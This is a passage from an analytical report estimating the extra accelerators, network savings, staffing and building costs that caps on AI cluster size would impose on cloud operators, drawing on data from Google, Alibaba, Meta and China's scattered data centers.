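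Google still uses this method. A pod of Ironwood chips has 144 blocks, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Four 2,048-chip jobs take up 128 of them, leaving 16 as spares. If servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, about 133 blocks would be fully working at once, just enough for all four jobs.

The wording of a cap therefore affects how many spares clusters need. A rule that limits how many chips may be joined, but not which ones, could let many clusters share a stock of spare blocks, which optical switches would connect as needed. A cluster restricted to a fixed set of chips could not draw on that stock. But inspectors would have to monitor the switches, because they could also join every block into one large cluster.

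Software can reduce the need for spares under any of these rules. Arfeen and colleagues let a damaged group keep running with fewer GPUs and a smaller share of the work. In a simulation with groups of 32, this cut the number of spare groups needed from 90 to 16, or to zero if the remaining GPUs in a damaged group could draw extra power. The method works inside a group, so a cap would not interfere with it. The researchers tested a prototype on only two servers.

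### What a smaller network saves

A large cluster needs several levels of switches. Accelerators connect to the lowest level, and the higher levels connect the switches below them. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (Cano, Brinza and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the standard design, in which every accelerator can send at full speed at once. With R ports per switch and L levels, the network can connect 2 × (R ÷ 2)^L accelerators. For each accelerator, it needs (2L − 1) ÷ R switches and L − 1 cables between switches. The next table uses switches with 64 ports.

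| Levels | Most accelerators | Switches per 1,000 accelerators | Cables between switches per 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 47 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 78 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 109 | 3,000 |

A cap of 256 would let a cloud replace a three-level network with separate two-level ones, saving 40 percent of the switches and half of the cables between switches. A cap of 64 would save 80 percent of the switches. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the cost per connection at $4,390 with two levels, 41 percent less than the $7,500 with three.

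The value of a cheaper network depends on the network's share of the total cost. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) gives 10 percent of data-center cost as a common network budget. Hedgehog's *Network CapEx Is the Smallest Line on Your AI Cluster BOM*, a blog post by a network supplier, estimates the network's cost at 3 to 15 percent of the price of the GPUs in a 1,024-GPU cluster. The share can be much higher in unusual designs. *UB-Mesh* (2025) starts with a very fast network that accounts for 67 percent of the system's cost and reduces that share to 20 percent. With the common 10 percent budget, a 41 percent saving on the network would lower the data center's cost by about 4 percent, roughly enough to pay for the spares in isolated clusters of 256 at the lower failure level.

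In practice, the saving is often smaller because clouds already build the upper levels with less capacity. The highest level in Meta's buildings can carry only 1/2.8 of the traffic that the accelerators could send. If the level below can carry all of it, removing the top level saves about 26 percent of the cables between switches instead of half. *RNG* (2026) finds the same pattern when three-level networks are replaced with a flat design, which saves between 9 and 45 percent of the switches and saves the least where the upper levels already have little capacity.

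Clouds can also remove network levels without dividing the cluster, so it can still train one large model. The *Rail-only* design (*Rail-only*, 2023) connects the first GPU in each fast-link group only to the first GPU in every other group, the second only to the second, and so on. Data for any other GPU travels over the fast links inside a group before or after crossing the network. For clusters of 32,768 and 65,536 GPUs, this saved 38 to 77 percent of the network cost, or $117 million to $234 million, while the calculated training speed stayed about the same.

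Another method splits each accelerator's connection among several parallel networks, called planes. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) considers a switch that can have 64 very fast ports or 512 slower ones. By the formula above, two levels of switches can connect 2,048 accelerators with 64 ports per switch, or 131,072 with 512 ports per switch. An uncapped cloud that builds this way already avoids the third level. Estimates of the uncapped fleet's cost should include that saving, which leaves much less for the cap to save.

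A tight cap could also save on the fast links inside racks. Shou and colleagues estimate that these links cost $9,563 per GPU in groups of 36 or 72 GPUs and $30,418 per GPU in groups of 576. A cap of 256 GPUs would rule out groups of 576, but shrinking groups from 72 to 36 would save nothing per GPU.

### Costs that grow with clusters or with sites

| Cost | What it grows with |
|---|---|
| Switches and cables inside a cluster | Accelerators, in steps as the network gains levels |
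| Control servers | Clusters, if each must run its own queue |
| Storage | Data, plus the number of separate stores |
| Fiber connection, guards, round-the-clock staff | Sites |
| Purchasing, software, specialist engineers | Companies |

Under a network cap, one set of control servers can run many clusters. If each cluster needed its own set, say three ordinary servers at $15,000 each, they would add 0.6 percent to the price of 256 H100s at about $31,000 each, 2.3 percent to the price of 64 and 18 percent to the price of eight. Large operators sometimes divide their control systems anyway. Reflection AI, for example, spread the test environments for its training over more than 20 clusters because one control system could not create them fast enough.

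Storage benefits more from sharing, because training jobs use it in bursts. Lablup's cluster had its own two-petabyte store, which ran at an average of 21.5 percent of its maximum speed when jobs loaded data after a restart and 16 percent when they saved checkpoints. At those average speeds, four clusters could have loaded data from one store at the same time, although even with one cluster, requests queued in the software between the servers and the store. If the clusters were fully separated, each site would have to buy enough storage speed for its own bursts.

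Purchasing would change little unless a rule required separate owners, because under any form of cap the same company can buy for all its clusters. Shou and colleagues took 60 percent off the retail prices of network parts to reflect wholesale discounts, so a buyer who paid retail would spend two and a half times as much on them.

### Buildings, power and staff

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI data center typically has a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, power equipment and other items. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a similar estimate from Foxconn, a Taiwanese server manufacturer. Foxconn's estimate includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, which leaves about $15 billion for everything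 else.

At 72 GPUs per rack, the Foxconn figures imply 3.9 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling. A cluster of 256 would therefore need about 1 megawatt, and full separation would turn a gigawatt site into about 1,000 small ones. Dividing the clusters inside the existing building would barely change the cost of power and cooling.

For a site with 1 gigawatt of servers, Epoch AI estimates a total yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, including the cost of capital. An earlier version of its model, for 100 megawatts, gave $10.8 million per megawatt. The newer version also assumes different servers and updated prices, so the 21 percent difference doesn't measure economies of scale.

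Some costs barely depend on a site's size. Keeping one technician or guard on duty at all hours takes about five employees. The next table assumes these employees cost $750,000 a year and a fiber connection and other fixed items cost another $250,000. It adds this $1 million to Epoch AI's yearly cost per megawatt.

| Accelerators at the site | Power | Yearly cost before the addition | Increase from $1 million |
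|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 MW | $2.1 million | 47% |
| 256 | 1 MW | $8.5 million | 12% |
| 4,096 | 16 MW | $136 million | 0.7% |
| 256,000 | 1,000 MW | $8.5 billion | 0.01% |

These increases are measured in money and the extra capacity in accelerators, so an estimate should convert one to the other before adding them. An owner could reduce the increases by leaving small sites unstaffed and sending technicians once a week, but broken servers would then wait an average of 3.5 days for a visit. At Meta's interruption rate, that would put another 0.8 percent of servers out of service, so the owner would need more spares.

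Small sites may also use more energy for cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.14, an estimate for data centers that specialize in AI. It also assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71 percent. On these assumptions, electricity for a gigawatt of servers costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total.

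A PUE of 1.5 would raise a small site's electricity bill by 32 percent but its total cost by only 2.2 percent. Foxconn expects a much larger electricity bill, $1.3 billion a year, and depreciation of six times that amount. With those figures, the same 32 percent increase would add about 4.5 percent to the two costs combined. Even a much less efficient small site would therefore lose less on energy than on staff, unless it had well over 256 accelerators.

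Construction could matter more than energy. Epoch AI converts the cost of buildings into a yearly charge of 13 percent, which covers wear and the cost of capital. On $14 billion, that is $1.8 billion a year, about a fifth of the yearly total. If small buildings cost 20 percent more per megawatt, the total would rise by about 4 percent.

### Rebuilding existing sites

An owner who converts an existing data center has already paid for the upper levels of its network, so removing them saves electricity but recovers only the resale value of the switches. In the *Rail-only* comparison, the simpler networks drew 1.7 to 6.9 megawatts less at peak. At Epoch AI's electricity price, that is worth at most $1.2 million to $5 million a year, a small fraction of the saving on new equipment. The owner may also have to buy the devices that limit traffic between clusters.

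Lost working time could cost more than the equipment. At $8.5 billion a year, each week that a gigawatt site is idle costs about $160 million and uses up 0.4 percent of its capacity over five years of service. The owner could convert one section at a time and keep the others running.

Full separation would require new buildings. Replacing the buildings and power equipment for a gigawatt of servers would cost at least another $14 billion, almost half the price of the computing hardware inside. The owner could recover some of this by selling or reusing the old site. Moving and reconnecting the chips would also keep them out of service for longer than changing the switches would.

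New sites avoid most of these costs, and small clusters can start running sooner. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google could not use a TPU v3 system until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. Since TPU v4, Google has put each block of 64 chips into service as soon as it was ready. A cap that applied only to new sites would give owners this benefit and require no changes to existing buildings, but the large clusters in those buildings would keep running until their chips wore out.

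## What existing small and isolated clusters show

Computing is already divided into separate clusters in many places. Chinese local governments have built hundreds of separate AI data centers, clouds run isolated regions for governments, and many companies own GPUs that nobody else can use. These clusters can help check the calculations, but their chips also sit idle for reasons unrelated to division, such as a lack of customers. A fair comparison would run the same work on the same kind of chips, both in separate clusters and in a shared pool.

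### China's scattered data centers

China's building boom began in 2022 with "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a state project that steers data centers to western regions where energy is cheap. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* counts more than 500 AI data centers that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched in 2023 and 2024. It also repeats a figure from an MIT Technology Review investigation, that up to 80 percent of the new computing resources were unused. That figure is a maximum, not an average, and it came from Chinese news outlets, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025).

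A few months later, four sources told Reuters (2025) that utilization was around 20 to 30 percent. *全国500座智算中心*, a Chinese commentary (赛格大道, 2026), cites two newer estimates, one from Inspur, a server maker, and one from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry. CAICT counts card-hours, which are the same as accelerator-hours.

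| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Early 2025 | New computing resources | Chinese news outlets |
| 20–30% used | Mid-2025 | Unspecified | Four sources of Reuters |
| 36.8% used | 2025 | Card-hours used, out of 3.8 billion supplied | CAICT |
| About 30% used | 2026 | Unspecified | Inspur |
| 71.4% filled | June 2026 | Rack space that holds equipment | Industry ministry |

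Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls the last figure a "utilization rate", but the Chinese term in 周 and 唐's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) refers to how full the racks are. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, points out in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that a data center could fill every rack and have no customers. He wants the industry to report separately how many chips are racked, how many are allocated and how many are doing useful work.

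CAICT's 36.8 percent is the closest of the five to an allocation ratio. It and Alibaba's 93 percent come from very different fleets, and most of the gap probably has little to do with dividing chips into separate clusters. Attributing the whole gap to division would imply that separate clusters need 153 percent extra capacity.

CAICT's figure probably covers only part of the country. Supplying 3.8 billion card-hours in a year takes about 434,000 accelerators. China's official AI computing capacity in mid-2025 was about 789 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a quintillion operations per second). To provide all of that, each accelerator would have had to be almost twice as fast as an H100.

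Demand was also too low for the number of chips that CAICT did count. Customers used about 1.4 billion card-hours, which a pool as heavily used as Alibaba's could have supplied from 1.5 billion available card-hours. The other 2.3 billion would have been surplus even if every center had shared one queue.

Rapid growth also lowers utilization. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146 percent in a year. At least 59 percent of that capacity is therefore less than a year old, and owners need time to install new chips, test them and find customers.

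### Why the Chinese centers are underused

Many centers are in the wrong place. Eastern Data, Western Computing aimed for a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many western sites had not met that target. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* adds that remote regions lacked fiber-optic cables and skilled workers. Provinces also used subsidies to compete for data centers, whether or not the centers had customers. 赛格大道 explains that local officials are judged by how much they invest and how many racks they install, while companies care about the cost of running the chips.

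Whether chips sit idle also depends on their type. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips alongside unused slower ones, and blames incompatible software, weak coordination between buyers and sellers, and poor scheduling. In *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (杨, 2026), Tencent's cloud chief said his company had never had quite enough computing power.

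Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, likewise find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this partly to the industry having first built for many small tenants. They sell a database of Chinese data centers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the usual estimates are wrong.

Small size cannot be the main cause of idle capacity, because some of the emptiest sites are huge. 赛格大道 describes a new hall at a western computing park that was designed for 100,000 accelerators but had less than 20 percent of its racks filled. That hall is far larger than any cluster the proposed caps would allow. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no cards in the company's cloud are idle.

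Some of the waste resembles the effect of a cap. Zheng notes that training needs large clusters while inference needs small instances, so a region can have enough chips in total but no room for a particular job. He also describes centers that are full at peak hours and idle at other times. Better routing could reduce both problems, but nobody has measured what share of the idle card-hours they account for.

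### China's plan to link the centers

The Chinese government responded by trying to pool the chips. In 2025, the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies on a network that would connect the centers and sell their surplus capacity. The government aimed to have standardized connections between public computing centers nationwide by 2028. The state planner also scrutinized new projects more closely and banned local governments from taking part in small ones.

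By late 2026, much of the physical network was in place. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports more than 70 transmission corridors between computing hubs and key regions, and 17 approved regional connection nodes. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that the national platform lists over 2,000 computing products and connects to more than 300 large models.

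Listing a chip in a database is much easier than scheduling work on it. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, divides the project into three stages, starting with gathering information on the country's computing resources. In July, IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) reported his estimate that this stage was 70 percent complete, with that share of the resources in a database that updates in real time. Customers can use such a database to find idle chips, but their jobs may still have to wait in separate queues.

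CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes how this works in Sichuan province. With "shallow" access, the regional platform can see a provider's chips and monitor their status. With "deep" access, it can also start and cancel rentals. China Mobile connected more than 540 petaflops in Sichuan, equal to about 550 H100s, and just over ten customers had ordered through the platform. (A thousand petaflops make one EFLOPS.)

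Shenzhen's platform is closer to the arrangement under a network cap. It brings together more than 130 pools across China, with over 17,000 petaflops of AI computing power between them. If that figure uses 16-bit arithmetic, the average pool has about 130 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the pod size in Scher and Thiergart's example. One start-up used the platform to train a model on chips in Guizhou, a province hundreds of kilometers away.

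Records from Shenzhen could therefore be a good test of how much shared scheduling helps small clusters, but they would need to include each pool's allocation ratio and waiting times before and after it joined. CAICT describes benefits such as less duplicated investment and better use of resources, but doesn't give these figures. Even a national before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026 while the government was linking the centers.

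### Government and sovereign cloud regions

Large clouds run isolated regions for governments and for customers who need their data under national control. These regions have their own customers and spare capacity, so they resemble clusters under operational separation, although a region can be much larger than any proposed cap. Comparing the list price of the same accelerator instance in isolated and ordinary regions seems like a simple way to measure the cost of separation.

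The trouble is that different costs can produce the same price. To break even, a cloud has to charge its cost per accelerator-hour divided by the share of hours it sells. In this invented example, the isolated region charges 25 percent more for two different reasons:

| Region | Cost per accelerator-hour | Share of hours sold | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $2.40 | 80% | $3.00 |
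| Isolated, with more idle chips | $2.40 | 64% | $3.75 |
| Isolated, with vetted staff and audits | $3.00 | 80% | $3.75 |

In the second row, the isolated region needs 25 percent more chips for the same work, while in the third it needs no extra chips. A cloud may also charge more because its government customers have few alternatives, or charge the same price everywhere and absorb the cost of the idle chips. The price difference therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for extra capacity.

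Customers can also face a further cost when an isolated region lacks newer products. If the region offers H100s but not yet B200s, a customer who needs the computing power of 100 B200s has to rent about 228 H100s. Comparing the hourly price of an H100 in the two regions wouldn't capture this cost. But the delay comes from how the cloud introduces new products in isolated regions, so a cap on cluster size wouldn't necessarily cause it.

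### Companies with their own GPUs

A company that buys GPUs for its own use also has an isolated cluster, with a single customer. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) reports a September survey of people at organizations with at least 100 employees and consultants to such organizations. Among those running AI in production, 81 percent said the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time, compared with 80 percent in August.

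The survey had 102 qualified respondents, so the margin of error is at least 8 percentage points either way. The answers are self-reported rather than measured on the chips. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organization rigorously tracks the return on its AI infrastructure, so some answers about idle time may be rough guesses.

Still, the result is about what queueing theory predicts for very small clusters. In the earlier calculation, a cluster with an average load of one instance needed four to keep waits rare, so its accelerators would be idle 75 percent of the time. A cluster with an average load of ten needed 16, so its accelerators would be idle 38 percent of the time. A company with just enough demand to keep one copy of a model busy could therefore accurately report that its GPUs are idle more than half the time, even if it managed them perfectly.

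Large companies with poor management could give the same answer. Some buy GPUs long before they have work for them because they fear a shortage, and some have teams that refuse to lend their GPUs to others. A survey could separate these causes from the effect of size only if it recorded how many GPUs each company has and compared small fleets with large ones that do similar work.

Figures from vendors of optimization software look even worse. Cast AI, for example, reports average GPU utilization of 5 percent. This is weak evidence about the effect of dividing chips into smaller clusters, because utilization can be that low even when nearly all GPUs are allocated. At Alibaba, online inference has a median SM utilization of only 6 percent in a fleet with 93 percent of its GPUs allocated. Cast AI also profits when customers believe they are wasting most of their chips.

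ScaleOps, which sells similar software, blames fixed allocations sized for peak demand. In *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026), its chief product officer describes a customer's workload that went from zero to 42 CPUs in under a minute and then fell idle again. Bursts like this are a good reason to share capacity, but a company can also waste capacity inside one large cluster if it reserves the peak amount for every program.

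### Merging separate pools

The best real-world evidence would come from a company that merged its teams' separate GPU pools and published figures from before and after. Because the company, the chips and most of the work would stay the same, the comparison would rule out many of the other explanations for idle chips in China.

Two systems described earlier come fairly close. Alibaba's model marketplace cut its use of GPUs sharply, but mostly through a kind of sharing that also works in small clusters. Meta's global queue relieved its most overloaded region, but the results don't show how many GPUs Meta saved overall.

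A merger usually brings other changes. Suppose a company has two pools of 500 GPUs, each with 80 percent of its GPUs allocated, and the merged pool reaches 90 percent with the same waiting times. The separate pools seem to need 12.5 percent more capacity for the same work. But the company may have installed a better scheduler at the same time. If that scheduler alone would have raised the allocation ratio by 4.6 percent, the median gain that Zeng and colleagues measured for their packing method, the separate pools would have reached 83.7 percent. They would then need only about 7.5 percent more capacity than the merged pool.

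Changes in behavior can also make the effect of merging clusters look larger. Teams with their own GPUs tend to keep some in reserve in case they cannot get them back, and a shared pool with guaranteed access gives them less reason to do so. A cap would not necessarily bring this hoarding back, because one cloud could still manage all the clusters and decide how much each customer may reserve.

Google's partition experiment avoided these problems by fitting the same jobs into smaller cells with the same scheduler. A company that has already merged its pools could run a similar test by replaying a month of its own jobs with the old boundaries restored. The estimate could then use the percentage of extra GPUs needed to keep waiting times the same. The Chinese figures, regional prices and company surveys cannot supply that percentage.

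## Adding up the cost for a whole fleet

Without a direct measurement, an estimate has to combine the separate losses. Take an imaginary cloud with 100,000 Nvidia B300s in eight-GPU servers. (A 72-GPU rack would not fit under a cap of 8 or 64.) Without a cap, one scheduler fills the fleet with this work:

| Work | Accelerators that must work together | Share of accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Up to 8 | 52% |
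| Serving users, larger models | 16–64 | 3% |
| Batch inference | Up to 8 | 22% |
| Interactive development | Up to 8 | 3% |
| Training | Up to 8 | 4% |
| Training | 9–64 | 6% |
| Training | 65–256 | 5% |
| Training | 257–4,096 | 5% |

The totals for each kind of work are roughly those Li and colleagues report for Alibaba, but the division by size is an assumption. User demand falls by 40 percent for twelve hours each night, as in the earlier example, so serving users takes 68,750 accelerators by day and 41,250 at night, or 55,000 on average.

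### Counting each idle chip once

Adding up the losses would count some chips twice. Eight accelerators that no waiting job can use may still handle a surge in requests or replace a broken server. Spare capacity that sits idle in the afternoon can run batch work overnight.

Two simple bounds deal with this overlap. If headroom alone requires 5.5 percent more accelerators, the other losses cannot reduce that, so the largest single loss is a lower bound on the extra capacity. If no idle accelerator ever serves two purposes, the losses multiply, and the upper bound is:

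(1 + first loss) × (1 + second loss) × ... − 1

The total loss can exceed the upper bound when one loss makes another worse. For example, spares set aside inside a cluster can leave too little room for a second large job.

A refitting experiment like Google's measures several losses together, so its result should replace the individual estimates of those losses. For example, an analyst who refitted Alibaba's trace under operational separation should not then add a packing loss.

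### The inputs

Each cell gives a low, middle and high loss, as a percentage of the accelerators that the permitted work would use without a cap. "Separated" means operational or full separation.

| Loss | Cap of 8 | Cap of 64 | Cap of 256 | Cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, network cap | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 7 | 0 / 1 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Imperfect routing, network cap | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
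| Packing, separated | 0 / 10 / 25 | 0 / 5 / 9 | 0 / 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Headroom, separated | 12 / 35 / 84 | 4 / 12 / 26 | 2 / 5.5 / 11 | 0.4 / 1 / 2 |
| Night work, separated | 1 / 16 / 16 | 1 / 5 / 8 | 1 / 4.5 / 8 | 0 / 3.5 / 7 |
| Spares, operational separation | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 10.5 | 0 / 0 / 4.4 | 0 / 0 / 0.3 |
| Spares, full separation | 0 / 0 / 89 | 3 / 10.5 / 18 | 1.3 / 4.4 / 9.5 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

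The **packing** values come from "Packing jobs of different sizes into small clusters". The 1 percent is calculated from Nvidia's simulation of racks. The 7 percent was measured in Alibaba's test of 128-GPU jobs confined to one switch, though that test counted lost places for jobs, not extra chips. The 3 percent is partly measured. Zeng and colleagues found that 6.5 percent of servers were partly filled in clusters of a few hundred GPUs, and half of each such server is assumed to be empty. The 9 percent is calculated from six free GPUs in a cluster of 64. The other packing values and the allowance for imperfect routing are assumptions.

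The **headroom** values (from "Headroom for fluctuating demand") are all calculated for copies that answer up to 20 requests at once. The low values assume one accelerator per copy, and the middle values assume eight. The high values also assume eight, but with bursts that double the random variation. Rounding up to whole copies would add 1 or 2 percent under a cap of 256 and about 6 percent under a cap of 64, and the high values leave room for that.

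The values for **night work** come from "Moving chips between inference and training". The low values are calculated for batch customers spread evenly over the clusters, and the high values for batch customers in only half of them. The middle values assume a point halfway between, except under a cap of 8, where a copy on eight accelerators fills the cluster and leaves none to lend.

The figures for **spares** come from "Spares, networks, buildings and staff for each cluster". Under operational separation, the low and middle values are based on the assumption that technicians quickly replace broken servers from a shared stock. The high values are for clusters that must hold their own spares. Under full separation, the middle values are based on 1 percent of servers being down, and the high values on 3.83 percent. The low values are based on the assumption that only 30 percent of the work needs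 a cluster at full strength. Some values under a cap of 8 are zero because a single server that is down 1 percent of the time just meets the reliability limit without a spare.

### Operational separation at 256, step by step

1. The cap forbids the training jobs above 256 accelerators, which use 5,000 accelerators. The remaining work uses 95,000.
2. Packing takes 3 percent more.
3. At the busiest hour, serving users takes 68,750 of the 95,000 accelerators, or 72 percent. In a cluster of 256, that is 185 accelerators, or about 23 copies with room for 463 requests. To run short no more than 5 percent of the time, the cluster can carry an average load r for which r + 1.65√r = 463. The answer is 429 requests, so the cluster needs 8.0 percent headroom. A single pool needs 0.4 percent. The cluster therefore needs 7.5 percent more capacity for its users, which is 5.5 percent of all its accelerators.
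4. Users free 27,500 accelerators for half of each day, equal to 13,750 around the clock, or 14.5 percent of 95,000. About 31 percent of the night work cannot reach them, so the loss is 4.5 percent.
5. The clusters share one stock of spares, so the loss from spares is close to zero.

The largest single loss is 5.5 percent, or about 5,200 accelerators. Compounding all three losses gives 1.03 × 1.055 × 1.045 = 1.136, a loss of 13.6 percent, or about 12,900 accelerators. If the middle inputs are right, the actual total should lie between these two figures.

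### Results for every cap

The next table repeats the calculation for each cap. A range at the start of a cell runs from the lower to the upper bound, both calculated with middle inputs. The brackets show the lower bound with low inputs and the upper bound with high inputs.

| Cap | Network cap | Operational separation | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% (0–1%) | 35–72% (12–167%) | 35–72% (12–404%) |
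| 64 | 1% (0–8%) | 12–23% (4–64%) | 12–36% (4–75%) |
| 256 | 1% (0–8%) | 5.5–14% (2–34%) | 5.5–19% (2–40%) |
| 4,096 | 0% (0–2%) | 3.5–4.5% (0.4–11%) | 3.5–5% (0.4–11%) |

The widest ranges apply only if every input is at its worst at once, which is unlikely. But even a 1 percent loss matters in a fleet this expensive. Li and colleagues note that a change of that size in utilization substantially affects Alibaba's operations.

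Scher and Thiergart, who propose the most detailed network limits, do not estimate how many extra chips a cloud would need. The closest published measurement comes from Google, where Verma and colleagues found that giving large users private cells took 20 to 150 percent more machines. Their test covered both packing and the sharing of reserved but unused capacity. If their lowest figure replaced the losses from packing, headroom and night work, the estimate for operational separation with a cap of 256 would rise to 20 percent, compared with the calculated 5.5 to 14 percent.

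Google's figure is probably too high for accelerators, because it includes the benefit of sharing each machine, and Alibaba's departments rarely share a GPU. But the private cells could be any size, unlike clusters under a cap, so the calculated range may be too low. Finding out by how much would require a refitting experiment on an accelerator fleet.

### Work the cap forbids

When the cap forbids some jobs, the accelerators they used become free, and this surplus can hide the loss. The last two columns of the next table show how many accelerators the cloud needs without those jobs.

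| Cap | Work forbidden | Accelerators freed | Fleet needed, network cap | Fleet needed, operational separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | 19,000 | 81,000 | 109,000–140,000 |
| 64 | 10% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 101,000–111,000 |
| 256 | 5% | 5,000 | 96,000 | 100,000–108,000 |
| 4,096 | 0% | 0 | 100,000 | 103,500–104,500 |

With a cap of 256 and operational separation, the cloud might need the same 100,000 accelerators as before, because it would lose 5 percent of its work but need 5,200 more accelerators for the rest. A regulator who looked only at the size of the fleet would wrongly conclude that the cap cost nothing.

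The share of work that a cap forbids depends heavily on the type of cloud. In the earlier example of a training-heavy cloud, a cap of 256 would forbid 31 percent of the work. Such a cloud would also have few small jobs to fill gaps, so even under a network cap, its packing loss could approach the 20 percent in the earlier example of 96-accelerator jobs.

### The price of the extra accelerators

Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) estimates from recent purchase orders that a rack of 72 B300s costs about $5.0 million, or $5.7 million installed, which is $79,000 per accelerator. The orders were small, and large clouds pay less. The rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator. Epoch AI puts buildings and power equipment at $14 billion per gigawatt, which adds $26,000 per accelerator. The middle estimate is therefore $105,000 per accelerator,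 assuming B300s cost about the same in eight-GPU servers.

A low estimate is $82,000 per GPU. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) attributes it to the research firm Bernstein, which put a rack of the older GB200s at $5.9 million, including physical infrastructure. A high estimate is $184,000 per GPU, based on Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt for the newer Rubin racks, as reported by Wccftech.

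A smaller network offsets part of the cost at new sites. Bernstein attributes about 13 percent of capital spending to networking, including 3 percent for switches. Subtracting the switches, network cards, network processors and copper cables leaves about 2.5 percent, which this estimate assigns to the connections between switches. A cap of 256 removes 40 percent of the switches and half of those connections, saving about 2.5 percent of the capital cost. A cap of 64 saves about 5 percent, and a cap of 8 slightly more. A cap of 4,096 saves nothing because clusters of that size still need three levels of switches.

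| Cap | Form | Cost of extra accelerators | Network saving | Net capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Network cap | None | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 64 | Network cap | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 256 | Network cap | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 4,096 | Network cap | None | None | None |
| 8 | Operational separation | $3.0–6.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5–5.7 billion |
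| 64 | Operational separation | $1.1–2.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.7–1.8 billion |
| 256 | Operational separation | $0.5–1.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3–1.1 billion |
| 4,096 | Operational separation | $0.4–0.5 billion | None | $0.4–0.5 billion |

For comparison, the whole uncapped fleet costs $10.5 billion. The negative numbers mean that permitted work could become slightly cheaper under a network cap if the cloud were building new sites. They exclude the cost of the devices that restrict traffic between clusters and the income lost from forbidden jobs. The saving at a cap of 256 could range from zero (at an existing site, or where an uncapped cloud already uses a simpler network) to about 5 percent of capital cost.

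### Yearly cost or rental price

Data Gravity puts the cost of an accelerator at about $20,200 a year, counting the price of the rack spread over five years and the rent for space and power. Epoch AI's method, which counts 24 percent of the price of servers and 13 percent of the price of buildings each year, gives a similar figure of about $22,000 per accelerator before electricity and staff. At Data Gravity's rate, the extra accelerators for operational separation at 256 would cost $105 million to $260 million a year.

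How long the chips last matters as much as the choice of method. Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt site rises from $8.5 billion a year to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Full separation also adds staff and other fixed costs at each site. At Data Gravity's rate, 256 accelerators cost about $5.2 million a year, so $1 million for these items adds 19 percent. The earlier figure of 12 percent was based on a cost of about $33,000 a year per accelerator. When extra capacity of 5.5 to 19 percent is included, the yearly cost rises by 26 to 41 percent. The total increase would be 99 to 142 percent with 64 accelerators per site and 5 to 6 percent with 4,096.

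Rental prices are far higher than the cost of owning the accelerators. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices on November 28 of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, or $95,000 for a full year of B300 rental. At the B300 price, the same extra accelerators would be worth $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year. Older chips are much cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53, so even for one type of chip the estimate depends on whether an analyst uses transaction or advertised prices.

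The purchase cost is the better measure if the cloud can buy more accelerators. If it cannot, it could have rented out each accelerator that the cap wastes, so the rental price is closer to the loss. The rental price already covers the building, electricity and staff, so adding them again would double-count them. Rental prices are a poor guide to what a cloud earns by serving its own models. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of tokens fell sharply this year while GPU rentals became more expensive. A cap on many clouds at once would probably push rental prices up further.

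### Electricity

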